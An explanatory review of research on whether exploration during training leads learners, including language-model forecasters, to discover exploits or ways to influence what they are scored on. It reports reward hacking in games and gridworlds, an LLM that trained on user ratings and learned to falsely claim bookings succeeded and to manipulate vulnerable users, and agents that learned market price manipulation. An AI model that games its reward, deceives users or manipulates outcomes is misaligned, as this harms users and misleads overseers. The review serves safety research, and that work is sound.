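An exploration bonus encourages a learner to try actions it rarely takes. A forecaster could then discover a new way to influence events or a better way to research them. Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. In games, wider search has uncovered exploits that ordinary training missed. In some simple text-based environments and simulated markets, learners got stuck on a poor strategy because they had never properly tried a better one.

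### Searching games for exploits

Game studios look for exploits so they can fix them before release. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at Electronic Arts tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26 (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026). They trained an attacker to score against it, rewarding each goal and giving smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and taking promising shots. If the attacker learns to score nearly every time from one spot, the goalie probably has a weakness there.

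The researchers used soft actor-critic, which has a built-in entropy bonus, because it explores well. But 20 runs from different random starts produced only two strategies: nine runs learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and 11 learned a backhand from the right. If each run had a 14% chance of learning some other strategy, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 runs, so the true chance per run was probably lower than 14%.

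Fuchs and colleagues then changed the reward. After each run they recorded the attacker's most common type of shot and its average position. Later runs earned nothing for the same type of shot within two metres of that position. Ten runs under this rule found the original two strategies and eight others. By the time the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, human testers had already found six of these strategies in sessions lasting hours. In a longer search of 30 runs, the first ten all found strategies that scored on more than 10% of attempts, but only three of the last 11 did.

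Some attackers scored without shooting. The researchers' software recorded only shots, so at first it did not exclude this strategy from later runs.

The learning algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the extra strategies did not come from a larger entropy bonus. Excluding the known strategies removed the rewards that had led every earlier run to the same two answers. A developer who blocks one means of influence and then retrains the forecaster changes the reward similarly. When Lyu and colleagues closed a loophole in a mathematics judge and retrained the model, it exploited another loophole.

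Two hockey searches with different random starts each found strategies that the other missed, so Fuchs and colleagues warn that an exploit's absence from a new search doesn't show that a fix has worked. Likewise, a forecaster that finishes training without influencing the events it forecasts may still have ways to do so that another run would find. But a hockey run took between 16 and 152 minutes on one computer, while a forecaster trained on live events may wait a day for each outcome, so it would get far fewer chances to find them.

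An earlier study from the same company removed the game's goal altogether. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded agents only for reaching new places on a map 500 metres square, with jumps, climbable walls and lifts. A place counted as new if it was more than five metres from everywhere the agents had already been. On its Nth visit, a place paid

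0.5 × (1 − N/500)

so the reward fell to zero by the 500th visit. With 320 agents training together, it took about 24 hours to cover 90% of the map, which the researchers estimated to have 25,000 reachable points. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas, even though they also restarted from rarely visited places. The novelty reward had taught the other agents to jump and climb.

The researchers planted bugs in the map, including a wall section that agents could walk through and surfaces that froze them in place. The agents found these and several others that nobody had planted. They climbed a badly sloped corner to reach a platform without using the lift, and fell into a gap they could not escape. In an early version of the map, they also got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

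These agents had no reason to keep using an exploit, because the reward for reaching a place faded with repeated visits. The study is therefore evidence that novelty rewards help a learner sample rare exploits, but it doesn't show whether training would reinforce those exploits. Fuchs and colleagues avoided novelty rewards because such rewards make agents worse at the game's own goal. A forecaster with a novelty bonus would be rewarded for both accuracy and novelty. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar combination in Wuji, a testing system that balances progress in the game with exploration. Wuji found three new bugs that developers confirmed.

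Adding agents can also widen exploration without a larger bonus. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that several curious agents working together covered more of a game than one did, and in less time.

### Surprises from open-ended search

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that found an exploit earlier algorithms had missed. Its task in the dungeon game NetHack was to reach a character called the Oracle, who is somewhere on levels four to nine. The researchers gave it an extra reward for what a language model judged to look like progress. The agent appeared to succeed in 40% of attempts, but it was spending its time on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould. This caused hallucinations that made monsters change their appearance at random. Once a nearby monster looked like the Oracle,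 the software counted the task as complete. The researchers speculated that the extra reward had led the agent to explore more deeply and encounter rarer parts of the game.

In another case, developers rewarded a simulated humanoid robot for finding new ways of moving, measured by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had also removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls over. The robot dropped to the floor and slid along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. The search for variety and the missing rule both made this possible, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

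In a third case, the noisy-television problem kept an agent playing Pokémon Red from exploring. The agent earned a bonus for each screen that looked new. It left the starting room, then stayed in a part of the first town where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. After its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent explored the rest of the map.

In Minecraft, one agent got stuck on an exploit that another agent, with different earlier training, avoided. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, a player can make the item appear without crafting it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that had first learned from a broad collection of human play discovered this trick and never learned even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. An agent that had also trained on the opening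 minutes of human games, when players usually make basic tools, did not get stuck this way. It already knew how to craft real tools, which led to much larger rewards later.

These stories show that exploits are possible, but not how often exploration leads to them. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 cases because the results were surprising, and some are useful discoveries, not exploits. People have little reason to submit a story about a search that found only the intended solution, so the same collection could have come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand. Most of the stories also lack a matching run with less exploration. The Minecraft case is more informative because it compares two agents, although they differed in their initial knowledge of the game, not in an exploration bonus.

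### When the exploit comes first

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied models that found an exploit almost immediately. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid, so that language models could play them as text. Some of the puzzles have both an *observed reward*, which is used in training, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers want.

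In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back. In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that the agent should avoid. Crossing the tile reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

The researchers used GRPO with groups of four to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the two largest, along with laps completed by a much larger model that they did not train on the task.

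| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B before training | −24 | −23 |
| Boat Race, 14B before training | −35 | −29 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, laps by Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24 | 48 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B after training (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B after training | about 40 | about 25 |

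The 14B runs on these tasks stopped before fully converging. In Boat Race, the trained models stepped back and forth on an arrow, and they never tried completing laps during training. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, because a model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, and training reinforces that before the model has tried anything else.

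The researchers tested several remedies. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the models with the same exploits, and a coefficient of 0.1 made their output incoherent. This fits the earlier finding that token-level entropy mostly varies a model's wording rather than its plan. Giving the models a longer record of their own moves did not help, and neither did a training method that assigns credit to individual steps. They also wrote a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but still settled on the shortcut after finding it.

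Lack of exploration explains only part of these failures. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away, so even a model that knew both routes perfectly would do better by taking it. More exploration could therefore delay the exploit but was unlikely to prevent it. The researchers report results with the exploration prompt only for this task.

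In Boat Race, laps scored about two points more than the exploit. The two scores come from different models and one is approximate, so there may be no real difference. If laps do score more, a rollout that completed laps in a group with three identical exploit loops would get an advantage of 1.5, the maximum for a GRPO group of four. But the model would first have to sample a whole lap.

In a third task, Island Navigation, finding the intended strategy did make a difference. The agent must walk to a goal without entering the water. Most models learned to walk straight into the water, because this ended the attempt quickly and avoided the penalty for each further step. Reaching the goal earns a far higher reward. One of three 14B runs learned to reach it and scored about 45, close to the maximum.

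A developer can also make the intended strategy more common before training starts. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 and its observed reward from −20 to 7. They did not train the model with this instruction, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted through training.

### Prices that stay high

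Economists disagree about whether pricing algorithms keep prices high because they have learned to collude or because they have explored too little. Much of the research uses *Q-learning*, in which an algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that simulated sellers using Q-learning consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the sellers went through a period of punishment and then gradually returned to high prices, so a seller's price influenced what its rivals charged later.

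Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed imperfect exploration as a different explanation for some high prices. They simulated operators that use batteries to buy, store and sell electricity. The operators' algorithms quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could produce such outcomes without any sophisticated strategy. They also showed that a regulator could improve the results by intervening during learning.

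*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) argues that both explanations can be right. Collusion is *genuine* if rivals' retaliation makes price cuts unprofitable, and *spurious* if a seller would gain from a cut but has not discovered this.

They tested the difference with two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and that customers will buy for up to 2. Suppose both sellers charge 1.90 and split a market of size 1 equally, so each earns 0.45. A seller that cuts its price to 1.80 takes the whole market and earns 0.80. If the other seller can't remember past prices, it can't retaliate, so the cut is worth making.

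If the rival does remember, it could respond by charging 1.07 from then on. A seller that matched this price would earn about 0.035 per round. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. The cut is worth making only if

0.80 + 0.035 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.45/(1 − δ)

which means δ must be below about 0.46. For a more patient seller, keeping the price high earns more. The sellers in the 2020 study punished a price cut only for a limited time, so they would have needed more patience than this to sustain the same price.

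The researchers compared two ways of exploring. In *optimistic initialisation*, the algorithm starts by overestimating the profit from every price. Each time it tries a price, it lowers that estimate, which leads it to try others until the estimates match its actual profits. In *random exploration*, the algorithm picks prices at random, often at first and then less often. Without memory, sellers using random exploration almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers using optimistic initialisation settled on much higher prices, although cutting them would have raised their profits. One likely reason is that they tried the lower prices while their rival was still experimenting, and did not try them again after the rival had settled.

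When the sellers could remember the previous round's prices, impatient sellers with random exploration still priced competitively, but patient ones earned more than 80% of the profit available to a monopolist and punished price cuts. Random exploration therefore got rid of high prices when undercutting was more profitable and led to them when collusion was more profitable.

Too much continuing exploration can prevent cooperation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored enough at random. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023; revised August 2026) examines what happens when firms choose their own exploration rates. An algorithm that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it can take advantage of a slower rival until the rival learns this too.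 Firms therefore tend to choose more exploration than would maximise their joint profit. Even so, Conjeaud proves that when neither firm could gain by changing its exploration rate, both earn more than they would under competition.

The outcome also depends on which prices the algorithms explore. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews evidence that collusion gives way to competitive pricing when exploration favours low prices, or when algorithms face opponents they did not train with. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies simpler software that estimates demand from a firm's past prices and sales, without modelling its competitors. It proves that if firms first try similar prices within a certain region, they can all end up charging more than the competitive price, without punishment or coordination.

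*Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) says researchers still dispute whether learned high prices reflect coordination or are a side effect of exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes recent work that warns against treating high algorithmic prices as proof of collusion.

There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. Evidence from real markets is hard to interpret. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose when both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the software affected prices, but it doesn't show whether the firms colluded.

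### Which strategy is rare, and which scores higher

Exploration helps most with a strategy that scores well but that the learner rarely tries. Whether this leads to more exploits depends on which strategy is rare at the start and which one gets the higher training score, regardless of what the developers wanted that score to measure.

| | The exploit scores higher | The intended strategy scores higher |
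|---|---|---|
| The exploit is rare | The exploit can take over, as in NetHack | The learner may try the exploit but drop it, as in Minecraft for the agent that could already make tools |
| The intended strategy is rare | The exploit remains, perhaps after a delay, as in Absent Supervisor | The intended strategy can take over, as in Island Navigation |

The same bonus could produce either result in a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster usually takes an action that raises an event's chance from 50% to 60%, and it forecasts 60%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.24. In 0.1% of rollouts it does careful research instead, which reduces the loss to 0.20. Under the plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, research would take about 25,000 steps to reach half of all rollouts. If exploration first raised research's share to 1%, it would then take about 2,700 steps.

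The same tenfold increase would lead a usually honest forecaster to adopt the strong lever about that much faster. This lever raises the chance to 95%.

A forecaster can use both research and a lever in the same rollout, so better research may reduce how much the lever improves the score without stopping the forecaster from using it. Suppose research shows that events that seemed to have an even chance have a 10% chance in half of cases and a 90% chance in the other half. The honest forecaster's expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The strong lever still gives a loss of 0.0475, so its advantage falls from 0.2025 to 0.0425. If exploration leads the forecaster to better research on questions like these, it weakens the incentive to interfere.

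When an event stays close to an even chance however much research the forecaster does, finding more honest strategies cannot remove the advantage of influencing it. The effect of exploration also depends on what the agent already does when training starts. The FutureWorld agent already searches the web in every rollout, so it doesn't have to discover basic research, though exploration might improve its research. If its developers added a tool that could influence events, the agent would probably use it much less often than web search at first.

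## Have trained learners discovered influence over what they are scored on?

Several trained learners have discovered influence over what they are scored on, nearly all of them in simulations whose designers had given them a way to exert it. Krueger and colleagues, who drew the distinction between hidden and revealed incentives, ran the original experiments. They built problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed to it. They then changed the training method and kept the scoring the same.

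### A forecast that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so forecasting zero for each gives the lowest expected loss at that step. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and a forecast of zero for it will have no error.

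The second number has a variance of 1, so forecasting just above 0.5 raises the learner's expected squared error from 1 to 1.25. But one step later, the learner avoids the first number's usual variance, σ². A learner that always forecasts just above 0.5 therefore does better in the long run whenever σ² is more than 0.25.

Plain gradient descent almost never found this strategy. Each update moves the second forecast to reduce the current error, which on average means moving it towards zero. The benefit comes a step later, when the update treats the first number's variance as fixed, so no update credits the forecast that reduced it.

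Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At fixed intervals, the software overwrites the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second forecast happens to be above 0.5 has a first number that is easy to predict when the software compares scores, so the software may copy that learner. Learners in large populations often ended up using the lever, although each still followed the same short-sighted gradient between copying steps.

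The effect was stronger with larger populations and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that already uses the lever. A shorter interval gives the software more chances to copy that learner and gradient descent less time to pull the learner's forecast back towards zero.

### Cooperating with a future self

A second test offers a choice between two actions. The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move is its own previous move:

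| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the immediate reward, so they should defect. Learners trained with a plain policy gradient did defect, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often cooperated.

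The starting policies help explain why population size mattered. Each learner's initial log odds of defecting came from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of learners began by cooperating more than 90% of the time. The chance that a population includes at least one such learner is 13% with 10 learners, 76% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000. The calculation is the same as for a rarely used lever, with learners in place of rollouts.

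Copying after every step also led to cooperation, even though the software then compared only immediate rewards. A learner's current reward depends on its previous move, which was probably the same as its current one. Krueger and colleagues give the example of five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 at first, so the software replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. But each defector soon earns −0.5 because its previous move was also a defection, while the remaining cooperators earn 0, and the software begins replacing defectors with copies of cooperators.

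### When random actions would hide an incentive

To check whether this correlation was enough by itself, the researchers removed the population and trained single learners with Q-learning. Each learner again counted only immediate rewards. It usually took the action with the higher estimated reward, but 10% of the time it acted at random.

In three of the five runs shown in the main results, the learner cooperated in about 80–90% of steps. Ten of the 30 runs overall ended this way, and the behaviour lasted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers gave each learner an invented memory of earning −0.5 by defecting after a defection, and had its first real move follow a cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always learned to defect.

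The learner prefers one move for long stretches, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its defection follows defection, which earns −0.5. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would look better, averaging 0 compared with −0.5 for cooperating.

During a cooperative stretch, an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once the learner switches to defecting, its repeated defections lower that estimate again. In the runs that failed the test, both estimates stayed at about −0.07, so the learner kept returning to cooperation.

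Fully random actions would have removed this cause. Each move would be equally likely after either previous move, so the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. More exploration would then have hidden the incentive, whereas it can reveal the incentive to a learner that has never tried the action that gives it influence. These estimates follow from the reward table. The researchers kept the rate of random actions at 10% and did not test others.

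A forecaster could form the same false association if today's forecast affected tomorrow's event. Suppose it forecasts high for weeks at a time, and each high forecast makes the next day's event easier to predict. High forecasts would then tend to coincide with good scores, even if training never credited a forecast with anything that happened later.

### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy at every step. If a learner gives up accuracy now to make the next step easier, the learner that takes its place gets the benefit. This lowers the first learner's score and raises the other's, so selection stops favouring the behaviour.

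In the simple tests, swapping reduced use of the hidden strategy to nearly the level of plain training, and none of the Q-learning runs with swapping ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was in small populations with very short intervals between copying. Ten learners with copying after every step still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

Context swapping only breaks links between an action and later scores. If the agent switches on the fan at the weather station and then submits a forecast, the fan improves that forecast's score, so moving the agent to another station the next day would not remove the incentive. Swapping also requires copies of the environment that don't affect one another, and a live forecaster has only one world.

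### A recommender that changes its readers

The largest of these experiments simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will choose, and the site puts one type at the top of the page, drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. The network then trains on the user's choice by supervised learning. The random draw provides some exploration, but the researchers did not vary the amount.

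When the recommender shows a type of article to a type of user, that type of user becomes more interested in it. How much the top article interests users also affects how likely they are to return. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, changing those tastes, or keeping the users who are easiest to predict.

The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each using 20 recommenders. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

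Some of this change would have happened anyway, because every recommendation affects users in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Recommenders with selection caused less change than those without it when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners could take advantage of the incentive. The threshold is specific to this simulation, and the overall pattern held only when the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

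Context swapping failed here. It slowed learning in the runs without selection and did not significantly affect the audience changes in the runs with selection. The copies of the site had diverged, so a recommender that moved between them kept encountering audiences with different tastes.

Something similar could happen to forecasters that learn only from recorded answers. Suppose a company ran 20 versions of a forecaster on live events and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. If one version's published forecasts happened to make events more predictable, this copying could spread that version, even though supervised learning would not reward its influence on events.

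### Ratings from users

Language models have learned to change the ratings that train them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

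Another setting is closer to that of a forecaster that can influence the events it forecasts. The user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, the simulation makes the experience a good one, and the user may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead and so raised its reward. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

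Each cycle of their training method collects conversations from the current model, then adjusts the model towards responses with good ratings and away from those with bad ones. The only exploration comes from randomness in the model's choice of words. The researchers were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles, because the original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly.

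They suggest that the method is good at picking up small changes in wording that raise ratings. If a slightly more encouraging answer already gets a better rating, the model can reach an extreme answer gradually, without sampling it at the start. Unlike a fan that is either on or off, a published forecast also allows this gradual progress, because a small change in the number can have a small effect on the event.

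Williams and colleagues expected better exploration to make the manipulation more effective, but they did not test this by varying exploration. A different training method gave similar results in preliminary runs. Much stronger models have replaced the one they used since 2024, so the experiment is best read as a sign that such a strategy can require little capability or exploration.

When only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else. A forecaster might likewise influence the outcomes of only a small share of its questions, which would be hard to notice in its average results.

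### Trading agents that move a price

A trader can affect a price by buying or selling, and researchers have asked whether a learning agent would learn to profit from this. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), a reinforcement learning agent simulates a trader who places fake orders to move the price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) that such early work gave the agent its manipulative actions in advance, and the agent learned only when to use them. They also cite a 2020 simulation by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm found a "pump and dump" pattern by itself in a market with trend-following traders.

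Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their own agent no ready-made manipulation. It can buy or sell any amount, within a limit, at each of 21 steps, and must finish with no shares. A trade of size v moves the price permanently by

0.0001 × |v|^0.1

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Because the exponent is so small, a large trade moves the price hardly more than a small one. Twenty purchases of one unit push the price up by 0.002 in total, while a single sale of 20 units pushes it down by only about 0.00013. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once. Each trade also has a cost that grows with the square of its size, which limits how much is worth trading.

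After 500 training episodes, the agent had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step. With equal purchases at each step, the best version of this pattern has an expected profit of about 0.0005, which matches the agent's average profit in the two calmer markets tested. A strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market, using just two trading speeds, earned 0.0013 to 0.0014 in the same markets.

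In the most volatile market, the agent's profit across 1,000 tests was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The same was true of strategies calculated with full knowledge, so the tests can't show whether the agent had learned anything useful there. This market was the most realistic of the three, since the researchers based its volatility on Microsoft's shares.

The agent explored by adding random noise to the size of its trades. The scale of the noise fell from 1 to a minimum of 0.1 during training. The researchers varied the market's volatility but not this noise, so the results don't show how much exploration the agent needed.

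The reward may also have helped the agent more than its profits suggest. At each step, the reward was the price times the amount the agent bought, minus a trading cost. This differs from the cash the agent would make, because buying shares costs money, and it directly encourages the agent to buy early. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first instead. The direction of its strategy therefore came from the form of the reward, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the agent worked out for itself that pushing up the price would be profitable later.

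A forecaster with a trading account could similarly influence the answer to a question such as whether a share will close above $50. If training scored only the forecast, a trade that settled the question would improve the forecaster's reward even if it lost money.

### How developers train language models to forecast

In 2025 and 2026, most published methods for training language models to forecast used GRPO or a close variant, and rewarded forecasts with some version of the Brier score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* established much of this approach with a 14-billion-parameter model. Some later systems used much larger models, and some let the model do its own research during training.

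*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model that searches for evidence itself. The table compares these systems with AlphaBet (Ye and colleagues) and FutureWorld (Han and colleagues).

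| System | Entropy bonus | KL penalty | Rollouts per group | What the model can do in training | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | 0.001 | 0.005 | 4 | Read headlines chosen in advance | Settled |
| Thinking Machines | None reported | None reported | 8 | Read research done in advance; build a probability distribution with tools | Settled |
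| Han and colleagues | None reported | None reported | 4 | Search the web | Open |
| Ye and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 16 | Search and read stored articles; run Python offline | Settled |
| Afifi and colleagues | None reported | None reported | 8 | Search the web, read pages and retrieve time series, all filtered by date | Settled |

"None reported" may not mean zero, because training software often has default settings. But none of these developers describes adding a count-based bonus or a curiosity reward. Most of the exploration comes from sampling each word from the model's own probabilities.

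Ye and colleagues also use clip-higher, a looser upper limit on updates. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a similar system that generates its training questions from daily news. When Ye and colleagues reproduced that system for comparison, they used a KL penalty of 0.005 and no entropy bonus.

Developers have less reason to add exploration when training models on forecasting than on mathematics, because forecasts of the same event seldom earn exactly equal rewards. Thinking Machines reports that Mantic could therefore train with groups of only eight rollouts and did not need to add variation. Its model would still learn nothing about a way to influence an event if none of the eight rollouts used it.

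Only one study in the table used an entropy bonus, and it used the same bonus for every algorithm, so the results can't show what the bonus did. Its effect probably still varied between algorithms, because leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage without changing the bonus. For a gain of 0.2 in a group of four, it makes the advantage about ten times smaller.

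The version without the division was less overconfident. It made 7.9% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 39.3% for standard GRPO. But it mixed Chinese into its English answers and sometimes wrote gibberish. A relatively stronger entropy bonus could have contributed to this, although the study did not test it.

The KL penalty in the same study is also weaker than it looks, because the developers reset the reference model to the current model at the start of each training round. The penalty therefore limits how far the model can move in one round, but not how far it can move from its starting point over many rounds. If the model rarely used some way of influencing what it is scored on, it could use it slightly more often in every round without the penalty growing.

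Training changes how these models use their tools. It reduced the average number of search attempts by Afifi and colleagues' model from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, while the model's forecasts improved. The model had learned to stop repeating searches that returned nothing useful. An outcome-based reward can therefore change what a model does before it forecasts, which would have to happen for it to learn to influence the events themselves.

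The number of rollouts would also limit what such a model could discover. Afifi and colleagues trained for 33 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, for a total of 16,896 rollouts. An action with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each rollout would appear about 17 times. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a rare action needed about 35 successful groups to have a 50% chance of becoming a habit.

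Four of the five systems trained on questions that were already settled, so there was no influence to discover. FutureWorld trains on events that are still open, but its agent can only search the web. Han and colleagues also describe Echo, which forecasts live events but rewards the quality of the agent's research instead of the outcome, so influencing an event would not directly raise its reward.

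*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses rewards of this kind as an alternative to outcome-only rewards, which it warns may reinforce shortcuts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends that developers report which actions receive credit during training. That information would show whether a method could reinforce actions that influence the forecasted events.

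### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that varies an exploration bonus in a forecaster with a working lever. The nearest ones each lack at least one part of it:

| Experiment | Scored on forecasts | Working lever | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test of Krueger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Population size and selection interval |
| User ratings, Williams and colleagues | No | Yes | Share of users open to manipulation |
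| Trading agent, Tsaknaki and colleagues | No | Yes | Market volatility |
| Alarm environment, Viteri and colleagues | No | No | Type of exploration reward, without training a learner |
| Zoom tool, Kim and colleagues | No | No | Entropy bonus |

The prediction test comes closest to testing the effect of exploration. Adding learners to a population makes it more likely that at least one of them uses the lever early on, much as an exploration bonus might make a single policy more likely to try it. But a bonus also changes what the learner is rewarded for, which adding learners does not, so it can affect how strongly training reinforces using the lever after the first try.

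## Can developers keep useful exploration without reinforcing influence?

A predictor learns to use a means of influence habitually only if it tries it and training then rewards it. Developers can therefore remove the means of influence from training, prevent rewards from reinforcing its use, reduce exploration, or penalise its use once they know about it.

### Training where there is nothing to influence

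The simplest precaution is to train on questions that have already resolved. Developers can then let the policy explore freely, and can even include a dummy fan that does nothing. If the outcome had an even chance, a rollout that runs the dummy fan and forecasts 95% scores much worse on average than the honest forecast of 50%. Training therefore discourages running the fan and forecasting 95%, a combination it would reinforce if the fan worked.

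Forecasts learned from an archive can be wrong for live events. Suppose an event happened 30% of the time in the archive, when nobody published a forecast, but has a probability of 0.2 + 0.5p once the forecaster publishes p. The trained system publishes 30%, and the event then happens 35% of the time. Retraining on the new records would move the forecast towards 40%, where it matches the event's probability, without rewarding influence, but the early forecasts would still be wrong. The forecaster also can't use an archive to practise gathering new information. It could learn more about a live event by phoning a shopkeeper, for example, but it can't practise this on last year's events, and the call might itself affect the event.

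Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a stricter version. Their Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset and prior beliefs. The results of its deployed forecasts must not produce training updates or affect which later version the developers keep. The rule about which version to keep matters because copying the best of several forecasters can spread influence even when each one learns by supervised updates. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training does not favour them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and the paper gives requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data but no finished algorithm.

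This design still leaves a choice when several forecasts would each come true, as in the bank-run example. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the choice moves from the Predictor to the surrounding software that decides what to publish. Bengio and colleagues want that software to follow written criteria that outsiders can audit.

Developers who need to train on live events can limit what the policy explores. They can give it read-only tools and apply an entropy bonus to its reasoning and stated forecast, but not to its tool calls. The policy would then have fewer chances to discover better research methods. The forecast itself could still influence the event if anyone acts on it, so developers would also have to keep training forecasts private.

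### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turn this privacy into a training rule for a system that also publishes forecasts. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers a question, and a random draw then occasionally hides the answer from everyone. In those "erasure" episodes, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other episodes people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. The reward is

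R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure episode and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule applied to the outcome F and the answer o. The best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts: the world in which people read the answer no longer affects the reward.

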